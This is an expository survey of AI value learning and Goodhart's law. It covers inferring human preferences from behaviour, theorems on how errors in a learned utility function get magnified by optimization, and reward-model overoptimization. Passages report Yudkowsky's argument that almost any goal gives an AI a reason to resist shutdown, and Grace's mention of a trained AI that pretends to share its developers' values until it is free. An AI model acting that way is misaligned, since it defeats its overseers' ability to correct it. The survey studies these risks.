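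The usual models treat people as rational apart from random noise. But real mistakes follow patterns, and Christiano doubted that describing them would be any easier than describing human behavior as a whole. Asking what the brain is optimizing doesn't help much either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

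Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's complete pattern of behavior, then a pair (p, R) fits the person when

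p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. For any reward function, some planner satisfies the equation, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given. So even a complete record of someone's behavior can't rule out any reward function.

Consider a driver who brakes for pedestrians, with occasional lapses of attention. Each row of the table explains everything he does equally well.

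| How the driver is assumed to plan | What he is inferred to want | What an AI maximizing that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some lapses | Pedestrians stay safe | Drive more safely than he does |
| Exactly backward, so that his choices defeat his aims | Pedestrians get hit | Hit pedestrians |
| The same way whatever he wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| By taking whichever action scores highest at that moment | To do exactly what he does | Copy him, lapses included |

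Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The last two rows of the table are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each adds almost nothing to a bare description of the behavior. The backward explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward.

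The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the last two, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated as a conjecture, with supporting arguments. Their simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

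Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that an AI that knows nothing about how people plan can't guarantee that it will lose less than half of the most it could possibly lose. Suppose its options are worth between 0 and 100 under the sensible reward, and the backward reward reverses the scale. An option worth 80 under the sensible reward is 20 short of the best if that reward is right, but 80 short if the backward one is. The safest choice is an option worth 50, which is 50 short in either case, or half the maximum loss of 100.

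Asking the driver what he wants doesn't avoid the problem. His answer is one more piece of behavior, and a driver who always defeats his own aims would give the same answer as a sensible one. To learn anything from the answer, the AI has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so.

In practice, nobody concludes that careful drivers want to hit people. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would suffice for an AI. The theorem therefore shows that part of Û has to come from somewhere other than observation, not that value learning is impossible. No amount of data will correct an error in that part.

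### How good a model of human error needs to be

A model of human mistakes will never be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a slightly wrong model leads to an only slightly wrong Û. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that it does only in some cases.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the one the AI infers. The proof changes the human's behavior only at the exact actions recorded, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice.

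Their positive result requires a condition on how behavior depends on reward. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, someone who has come to prefer it to vanilla must not switch back. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ for the numbers the AI infers, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model,

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, with both simulated and real human data, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

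This is encouraging for narrow learning, but much less so for an AI that must meet the robustness criterion. The model's error is an average over situations the human encountered, and an ambitious learner will go beyond those situations. Hong and colleagues also explain that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they can't put an upper limit on the harm from acting on the learned reward without knowing where the AI will use it.

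Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure distance. Suppose the true reward is 0.001 for helping someone and −0.001 for harming them, and the AI learns these values with the signs reversed. The true and learned rewards differ by only 0.002 for each action, but an AI that maximizes the learned one will always choose harm. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank all possible behaviors in the same order. Using this kind of measure, they conclude that a very mild mistake about how people turn preferences into behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

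People may also be learning what they want while the AI watches them, like someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they love thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one, the AI can assume only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as always taking the best option. The AI can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much the person values the other options.

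In the other version, the person makes repeated, somewhat random choices, and a known formula describes how much more often they pick better options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the AI can then estimate the whole reward function from how often the person makes each choice. But the AI can't tell from these frequencies alone how strongly the person responds to differences in value, and the estimate depends on that. If someone watches thrillers three times as often as comedies, the formula puts the gap in value at about 1.1 units if their choices are fairly noisy, and at half that if they respond twice as strongly.

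A narrow learner that suggests films from a fixed list may only need to learn which option is best. An ambitious learner also needs the rest of the ranking, because it has to compare outcomes the person never had the chance to choose.

### Inferring values from other values

Even an AI that interprets every human action correctly would also face what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their behavior shows. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but they help little with unprecedented events. The problem grows with the AI's power, because an AI with superhuman abilities has to predict how people would judge catastrophes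 that have never happened, while a program that picks the next song has to predict only their taste in songs.

De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a structure that makes them more predictable than they look. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that this cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. An AI could similarly infer values it has never observed from values it already knows.

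His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is the difference that o makes to its expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 15 percent to 5 percent. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is −5 − (−15) = 10. If she were immune to flu anyway, it would be 0.

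An ordinary utility function would record that Miriam likes being vaccinated against the flu and likes being well, but not that she wants the vaccine in order to stay well. An AI that had learned her reasons would stop vaccinating people once the flu had died out, but one that had learned to value vaccination in itself might continue long afterward.

The proposal answers part of the worry about unfamiliar situations. An AI that knows people want to live could work out that they don't want an unprecedented plague. But it still needs to know the basic values, r(o), and de Font-Reaulx assumes that it has read behavior correctly, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be difficult. His method also helps less where the basic values give no clear answer, as may happen with copied minds. He leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as whether it should bring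 cigarettes to someone who enjoys smoking only because they think it is harmless. Answering that requires a view about which human choices are mistakes.

### Whether intelligence requires a utility function

Faced with these difficulties, Shah used the second part of the sequence to reconsider why anyone had thought an AI needed the right utility function. He reconstructed the usual argument when he concluded the sequence in 2019. According to this argument, people can't exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because it would notice the weakness and fix it. An agent that nobody can exploit must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, for example, will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. So designers can influence only the utility function of a superintelligent AI, and they must get it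 almost exactly right, because human value is complex and, by Goodhart's law, optimizing a slightly wrong utility function leads to bad outcomes.

Shah argued that an AI's intelligence does not imply that it has a simple utility function. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. We therefore can't predict anything about what a superintelligent AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. His example is a pocket calculator, which would have looked very intelligent to people who had never seen one. If they described it as an agent with the goal of giving correct answers, they would wrongly predict that it resists being smashed with a hammer.

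He didn't conclude that AI is safe. He thought all the classic concerns would apply to an AI built to explicitly maximize a simple utility function, and that people would probably build systems that pursue goals. But if people build these systems by choice, they could also choose other designs, including ones that keep using information from humans to stay on course. The robustness criterion would then apply to one kind of AI, and people could avoid it by not building that kind.

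Shah acknowledged that other capable researchers disagreed. In one reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that coherence arguments do imply a pressure on advanced AI to consistently do whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This pressure is weaker than a logical necessity, but it would still matter to anyone who hoped that an AI would stay as free of goals as a calculator.

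### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, describes two routes to a safe AI and warns against confusing them. The first is to build a sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what people would want under ideal conditions. His version of this target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. People could safely let such an AI optimize every galaxy it can reach, even if it ignored all attempts to stop it. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but lets them stop and correct it.

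Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains that a sovereign AI would obey commands only in a loose sense. It would treat a command as some information about what the speaker wants, then do what it judged the speaker to want, which it would probably have known already.

The robustness criterion applies in full only to the sovereign, because nobody can correct its Û once it is running. A corrigible AI can have a Û that fails this test, as long as people notice the problem in time and the AI stops when told to. The same is true of Christiano's narrow learner, which helps its users stay in control.

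Yudkowsky thinks both routes will fail in practice. He considers human values too complicated to teach to a sovereign on the first attempt, and he expects no second attempt if the first AI powerful enough to kill everyone has the wrong goals. He also argues that an AI's knowledge would improve faster than its values. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them, but nothing similar corrects a utility function that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. He thinks human feedback doesn't solve this, because people make systematic errors when they judge an AI's behavior, and an AI that learns their ratings perfectly will learn those errors too.

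Yudkowsky doubts corrigibility because he thinks almost any goal, even fetching coffee, gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterward. Researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, but they didn't find one. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The training may work on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

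In the edition of the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky writes that he isn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, and that anyone who leaves some survivors has solved the problem. He would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A corrigible AI with a badly flawed Û could meet that standard by doing the task and then letting people switch it off, whereas a sovereign with the same Û would keep optimizing after the task was done.

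## Theorems on which errors hard optimization magnifies, 2018 to 2026

Nobody can correct Û once a sovereign AI is running, so it matters which errors in Û would ruin the outcome and which would barely affect it. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems about this. Optimizing a flawed Û looks almost harmless in some of them and disastrous in others, mostly because they assume different kinds of error.

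### When small errors stay small

Suppose Û is never off by more than ε for any outcome the AI can reach. Let x̂ be the outcome with the highest Û and x* the outcome with the highest U. Then

U(x̂) ≥ Û(x̂) − ε ≥ Û(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI preferred x̂ to x*. So the AI loses at most 2ε, however many outcomes it searches. If utilities run from 0 to 100 and Û is never off by more than 1, the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best possible outcome. This meets the strictest of the three standards, closeness to the best. It also meets the other two if the best reachable outcome exceeds them by at least 2ε.

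In the discussion under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. His examples are a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they made and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Neither measure even approximated its goal once people had changed their behavior. The argument also applies to Carlsmith's version of the fragility claim, which says that slightly different values lead to very different futures under extreme optimization. That claim fails if "slightly different" means close for every reachable outcome.

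*Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018), an Alignment Forum post, shows that a maximizer needs even less than this. Its Û must not underrate x* by more than ε or overrate x̂ by more than ε. It can underrate bad outcomes by any amount, since the AI had no reason to choose them anyway.

The post illustrates this with a world that is a line of numbers, where the only thing of value is being at exactly 1. A Û that rewards only being at 0.999 puts the reward just 0.001 away from the right position, but an AI that maximizes it achieves nothing of value. Another Û gives 0.999 for being at 1, 0.001 for being at 0.999, and −10 for being at 2. Being at 2 is worth 0, so this Û is off by 10 there, but an AI that maximizes it still goes to 1.

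x* can also be whatever a human would have done, rather than the best outcome. The AI is then at most 2ε worse than the human and may be much better. The post sketches a procedure for achieving this, which starts by fitting Û to human behavior that people have scored. The AI then maximizes Û, the programmers lower the score of whatever it did while taking care not to underrate the human behavior, and the cycle repeats. The post calls this a very flawed proposal, meant only to show how the conditions might be used. Such a Û would also tend to steer the AI back toward things people have already done, which limits how far it could surpass them.

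The condition on x̂ is much harder to meet than the one on x*, because a wide search for a high Û tends to find outcomes for which Û is too high, as in the waiting-list example.

### Low average error and high regret

In the discussion under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, welcomed the result but thought a limit on every error was very unrealistic. He found it more plausible that Û would have a low average error over some collection of cases, such as the plans people might think of, but could have a very large error in a few others, such as when the AI fools the measure entirely.

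Suppose an AI has a million options with true values between 0 and 1, and it scores them with a learned estimate, Û. Û is off by at most 0.01 for every option except one, which is worth 0 but scores 1.2. No other option can score above 1.01, so the AI chooses the bad one whenever it comes across it. This happens about 0.1 percent of the time if the AI takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 random draws, about 63 percent of the time with a million draws, and always with a full search. A full search therefore gets the worst possible result, even though Û's average error is at most about 0.01.

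Testing wouldn't help much. An engineer who checks 1,000 options at random also has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the error, and would need to check about 3 million to have a 95 percent chance.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure failure by regret, which is how far the AI's behavior falls short of the best available behavior. A sufficiently low average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every situation. A simple version of the argument shows how low the error has to be. If every option turns up in the data with a probability of at least m, a single error of size e adds at least m × e to the average. No error can then exceed the average divided by m, so

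loss ≤ 2 × average error / m.

With a million equally common options, m is one millionth, so guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.02 would require an average error below one hundred-millionth.

The negative result is that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic sets of data on which a learned reward can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. This happens when the AI can behave badly while staying in situations that are rare in the data, because the reward can be badly wrong there without raising the average error much. Penalizing the AI for departing from its original behavior, as developers of language models often do, doesn't remove the problem.

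Regret measures how far the result falls short of the best available one, so the theorem is about the near-best standard, but the regret can be large enough to violate the other two standards as well. The assumptions closely fit ambitious value learning, since Û would come from data about ordinary life and the AI would then use it to choose among extraordinary futures. The theorem proves only that a harmful Û with a low training error can exist, not that learning will usually produce one.

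### The forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, as in the hospital whose best-looking plans were partly lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, illustrates this form with choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest form to deal with. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In the hospital example, halving each plan's score gives an unbiased estimate of its merit. Every score there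 is equally noisy, so the same plan stays on top, but the managers are no longer disappointed. When some scores are much noisier than others, discounting can also lead to a better choice.

Extremal Goodhart, the form in the waiting-list example, can arise in two ways. Sometimes the relationship between measure and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose x kilograms of fertilizer raise a field's harvest by x − x²/100, and farmers have never used more than 5 kilograms. Their records lie close to a straight line that predicts a gain of 5 at 5 kilograms, where the true gain is 4.75.

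An AI that has learned Û = x will always use as much fertilizer as it can get. With 10 kilograms available, this is the right choice. With 200 kilograms available, it uses them all and the harvest falls by 200, whereas using 50 would have raised it by 25. Û is the same in both cases, but the reachable set is larger in the second. The robustness criterion requires a good result for every reachable set to exclude a Û like this one.

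The relationship can also change at some threshold. A wind gauge may be accurate in normal weather but read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict the damage. Even perfect knowledge of the relationship below the threshold would not reveal the change. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to estimating within the range of one's data and the extremal form to estimating beyond it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the system may behave well until it becomes powerful enough to leave the familiar range.

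A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* said that its result covers only the regressional form, because it assumes a correct model of the system and no adversary. The 2ε limit technically holds whatever causes the errors, as long as they are small for every reachable outcome, but in the extremal form some of them are large.

In the other two forms, someone acts on the system rather than only selecting from it. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the connection between measure and goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching anyone anything, and a company that builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure. The usual example is the bounty on snakes, though Manheim and Garrabrant hint that the story may not be true. Any learned Û that scores signs of well-being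 rather than well-being itself is vulnerable to both forms. The AI could produce the signs directly, and people who knew which signs Û scored could fake them.

### Light and heavy tails

Random noise can do more harm than it did in the hospital, depending on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors have light tails if their frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, as it does for a bell curve, and heavy tails if it falls more slowly.

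In the hospital example, the plans' merits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One scorer makes a bell-curve error with the same standard deviation on every plan. A second scorer rates 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the remaining one by at least 1. A quarter of these overestimates exceed 2, and one in a hundred exceeds 10. The second scorer is far more accurate on average, with an average error of 0.002 compared with 0.8 for the first. The table gives the average merit of the plans that reach a given score.

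| Minimum score | Average merit with bell-curve errors | Average merit with rare, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The second scorer is better at picking out plans that are merely very good. But excellent plans become rare much faster than large errors do, so nearly all of its highest-scoring plans are ordinary ones that it has overrated. As the minimum score rises further, the average merit of the plans that meet it approaches 0, the average for plans picked at random.

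El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as the measure is optimized further. They prove that the change depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The heavy-tailed scorer in the table illustrates something like the weak law, because the managers' effort is eventually wasted but doesn't leave them with a plan worse than average.

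Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the distinction to language model training. Developers often train a model to write answers that a learned reward model scores highly, and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

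"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty for diverging from the original model lets the best-scoring model reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models that stay very close to the original score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than it.

Suppose the original model gives a meaningless answer once in a trillion tries, and the reward model scores that answer at a million. A new model that gives it once in a thousand tries has an average score about 1,000 higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02, where 0 means no change. The other 999 in every thousand answers are as good as before, so the higher score brings people no benefit and very little harm.

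"Catastrophic" is therefore a strong word for what the theorem shows. The new model falls far short of the near-best standard and doesn't improve on the status quo, which a good outcome would have to do. But it need not cause a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

Kwa and his colleagues also examined the scores that existing reward models gave to sampled text, and used a search method to look for extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails. The researchers warn that future sources of reward may still have heavy tails, which are common in many real-world settings. Experiments that optimize models against learned rewards test the practical effects more directly.

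Light tails alone would not make Û safe. In the million-option example the errors are light-tailed, since none exceeds 1.2, but a full search still picks the worst option. The positive theorem avoids this by assuming that the size of an error is independent of how good the outcome is. A learned Û could easily violate that assumption. For example, a plan that strikes patients off the waiting list gets a high score because of the same feature that makes it bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without assuming independence.

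Maier and colleagues combine these formal results with their argument that training never satisfies an objective perfectly. They conclude that the inevitable gap between the measure and the intended goal makes general-purpose AI a candidate for the strong form of Goodhart's law. It is only a candidate because a gap alone doesn't show that the strong form applies. The harm depends on how large the errors become in extreme cases and whether they coincide with bad outcomes, and nobody has measured either for a utility function that covers everything people care about.

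### Leaving out something people value

Yudkowsky's imagined minds each lacked a whole component of human value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model such omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, U rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The AI's utility function includes only some of the attributes, and the AI changes the world step by step to increase that function.

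If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the AI can raise its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that counts. This happens even if the AI has no hostility to the omitted attributes. Neth's world of happiness and beauty is an example of this model.

How much people lose depends on how U changes as an attribute runs out. Suppose a region has 100 units of water to divide between crops, c, and its river, r, and the AI counts only the crops. The table compares two possible true utility functions as the AI diverts more of the river.

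| Crops | River | U = √c + √r | U = ln c + ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | minus infinity |

Under the first function, people can do without a river, and they lose about 29 percent of the best possible value. Under the second, each halving of the river does as much harm as the last, so the damage has no limit. The outcomes in both columns of the table fail the near-best standard, but only the second is catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for optimizing an incomplete function to drive true utility arbitrarily low.

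*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the theorem as a formal version of the intuition that leaving out some human preferences can be catastrophic when an AI uses resources optimally. It adds that neither this work nor several other studies of Goodhart's law directly address what a model must contain to be informative about human extinction. This limitation applies to the water example, which assumes that the AI can transfer all the water and that people cannot stop it, but does not show whether a real AI could get into that position.

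The model also assumes that attributes only compete. If farmers need the river to transport their crops, an AI that counts only crops has a reason to keep some water in it. The model further assumes that Û gives the omitted attribute no weight. Suppose U is √c + √r and Û includes the river at half its proper weight. The AI then leaves 20 units in the river, and U is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5 percent. The theorem therefore applies to a learned Û that omits an attribute entirely, perhaps because that attribute never varied in the data, but not to one that includes every attribute with slightly wrong weights.

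Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two changes that can improve results. The AI's utility function can refer to the full state of the world, so that it can penalize changes to attributes nobody mentioned, or people can keep updating the function as the AI works. The second change depends on the AI accepting correction, which a sovereign would not need to do.

### Why true utility can rise and then fall

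Even if Û includes every attribute, optimizing it can first improve the world and then make it worse. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each way an AI can behave corresponds to a point in a many-sided region, and the point's coordinates are roughly how often the AI takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction while staying inside the region.

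Suppose a city has spent none of its budget of 10, which it will divide between roads, x, and parks, y. The true utility is U = x + 2y, but the AI has learned Û = 2x + y. The directions in which U and Û increase fastest are about 37 degrees apart, so spending that raises Û fastest also raises U.

The AI moves in the direction of Û, spending twice as much on roads as on parks, until the budget runs out with 6.7 on roads and 3.3 on parks. By then U has risen from 0 to 13.3. After that, the AI can raise Û only by moving money from parks to roads. It ends with 10 on roads and nothing on parks, and U falls to 10. Spending everything on parks would have given the highest possible U, 20.

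After the AI reaches the limit, U falls only if the angle between Û and U is larger than the angle between Û and a line perpendicular to that limit. Here the second angle is about 18 degrees, and the first is larger. If U were 1.2x + y, the first angle would be only about 13 degrees, and shifting money to roads would have kept raising U, from 11.3 to 12. In realistic problems the AI reaches many limits one after another, and U may start to fall at any of them.

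Karwowski and colleagues use this result to design a rule for stopping early. If the programmers know the largest possible angle between Û and U, the AI can stop as soon as its next step might lower some U within that angle. In the city, it would stop when the budget runs out. This guarantees that optimization doesn't start to undo the gains it has made, which bears on the requirement that a good outcome beat the status quo. But the AI may stop too soon. If U was really 1.2x + y, it misses the last 0.7 units of value. An AI with this rule also no longer maximizes Û, so the rule avoids the robustness criterion instead of meeting it.

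A commenter on the blog post suspected that the rule would stop an AI too soon to be useful. In a video game where Mario earns points for going right, his first steps also make him more likely to fall into a pit. An AI that had to allow that falling into pits might be good would stop before jumping the first one. Another participant replied that a limit on the angle rules out goals this perverse.

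Knowing the angle is the harder problem. Wentworth objected that the theorem assumes the measure approximates the goal, whereas in real cases of Goodhart's law it no longer does so at all. A defender of the paper partly agreed. The angle gives equal weight to all situations and actions, while people usually judge the similarity of two functions by ordinary behavior. Two functions can agree almost perfectly on that behavior and still have a large angle between them. The defender also acknowledged that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to estimate. Showing that a learned Û has a small angle to the goal would require checking it in situations nobody has seen.

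### Treating means as ends

The way people make choices is likely to cause one kind of error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

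A means is valuable because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues therefore distinguish the reward of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards people can expect afterward. A learned reward function confuses the two to the degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

They prove that even a small β can be disastrous in a world with three states. The first state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. The second has a reward of −1 and leads to the third, which has a large reward and leads back to the first.

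The states are like ordinary life, packing, and a holiday. Suppose the holiday is worth 100, and a person who returns from one must wait 98 days, on average, for the next chance to pack. Each cycle then takes about 100 days and brings a total of 99, or 0.99 a day, which is the best possible average.

Suppose an AI has noticed that people willingly pack, and scores packing at 5 instead of −1. By its own function, taking holidays averages 1.05 a day, but people can pack again every day, and endless packing averages 5. The AI therefore arranges for everyone to pack forever, at a true value of −1 a day, the lowest average possible in this world. It would do the same for any packing score above about 1.01. In the formula, a β of slightly more than 2 percent is enough to cause this.

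This is consistent with the 2ε limit, even though the score for packing needs to be wrong by only about 2 on a scale that reaches 100. The limit applies to the daily average, and the best daily average is only 0.99, so an error of 2 a day is larger than everything people stand to gain from holidays. Whether an error is small depends on the differences between the lives people can have, not on the value of their best moments.

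Common learning methods can produce this confusion. Developers often show people pairs of short clips of an AI's behavior, ask which is better, and infer a reward function by assuming that people judge only what happens in the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. For example, someone may prefer a clip that ends with a packed suitcase to one that ends with an empty suitcase because they expect a holiday to follow.

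Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way, and the method receives unlimited data about single steps that connect all the states, the learned function equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). In the packing example, an AI that maximized the learned function would make people pack forever if a holiday is worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues say still leads to severe misalignment.

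Here a standard learning method applied to ordinary human choices produces the flawed Û, so the theorem is more relevant to value learning than one that simply assumes a flaw. The outcome also fails all three standards if a life of endless packing is bad enough. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to learn separately what people value for its own sake targets the same confusion, but it would have to separate those values very accurately to help in this example.

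The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best outcomes can't happen often and a useful but unrewarding step can be repeated at will, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also doubt that real learned rewards would fit their formula exactly. Many things that are useful as means don't have this structure. People can enjoy good health, for example, for as long as it lasts. An AI that mistook health for an end in itself might be overcautious on people's behalf, but it would not make them spend their lives packing.

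## Whether errors in learned values are the dangerous kind, 2019 to 2023

The theorems show that one large error in Û can ruin an outcome while many small ones may barely affect it, but they don't establish which kind an AI would make if it learned human values from a lot of data. Katja Grace doubted in 2019 that such an AI would make the ruinous kind, and she developed the argument in 2022. Most of her critics accepted that machine learning captures complicated concepts well but disagreed with her about what happens when a powerful AI optimizes for what it has learned.

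### Missing noses

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace argues that the usual stories about fragile value show only that value doesn't survive the removal of a whole component. In these stories, someone writes down what makes a life good and forgets boredom or consciousness. She finds "fragile" a strange word for this, because the stories imply little about smaller errors, which she expects from a system that learns from many examples.

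Grace compared values with faces. Someone could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But software that has learned from photographs doesn't leave out noses. She showed eight portraits from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, without picking the best ones, and noted that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but she guessed that developers could make such failures quite rare if they cared to.

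Grace thinks that an adult who writes down human values from memory and leaves out boredom is making the same kind of mistake as a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She suspects that people remembered the conclusion and didn't revise it when deep learning began to capture faces better than anyone could describe them.

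In 2019 she had also defended the handwritten version. She argued that the imagined disasters come from a writer who spends an hour or so thinking of ways a more ignorant person might go wrong, whereas a hundred people who spent a hundred years on a very detailed description might get fairly close. She didn't expect them, or machine learning, to arrive at exactly human values.

Grace uses d for the distance between human values and the values an AI ends up with after training. Having a limited number of examples increases d, but this part of the error shrinks with more data. If people also learn many of their values from examples, their values may differ from each other's by a similar amount, and developers could probably make machine learning more accurate than human learning. Training could also produce an AI with different goals that pretends to share its developers' values until it is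 free to pursue its own. In that case d could be almost any size, though the fault would not be in Û. If developers avoid this, Grace thinks d may be very small, and it need not be zero, since people's own values differ.

The comparison with faces is good evidence that learning from data avoids the crudest omissions, but weaker evidence about values that people rarely have to act on. Every portrait in the training data has a nose, so a system will almost certainly learn about noses. Nobody has had to choose between a world of conscious people and an identical-looking world without consciousness, so the record of human choices contains much less information about how strongly people would prefer the conscious world.

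### A disaster close to human values

Grace also challenges her critics to describe a utility function that is so close to a human one that an AI could have it after plenty of training, yet is an absolute disaster. She wonders whether they have in mind an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

Errors of that sort often do little harm. Suppose the value of a world is the square root of the resources that go to joy plus the square root of those that go to satisfaction, and an AI with 100 units of resources gives satisfaction 10 percent too much weight. It puts about 55 units into satisfaction and 45 into joy, when 50 each would be best. This loses about 0.1 percent of the best possible value, and the percentage stays the same if the AI does this on every planet it can reach.

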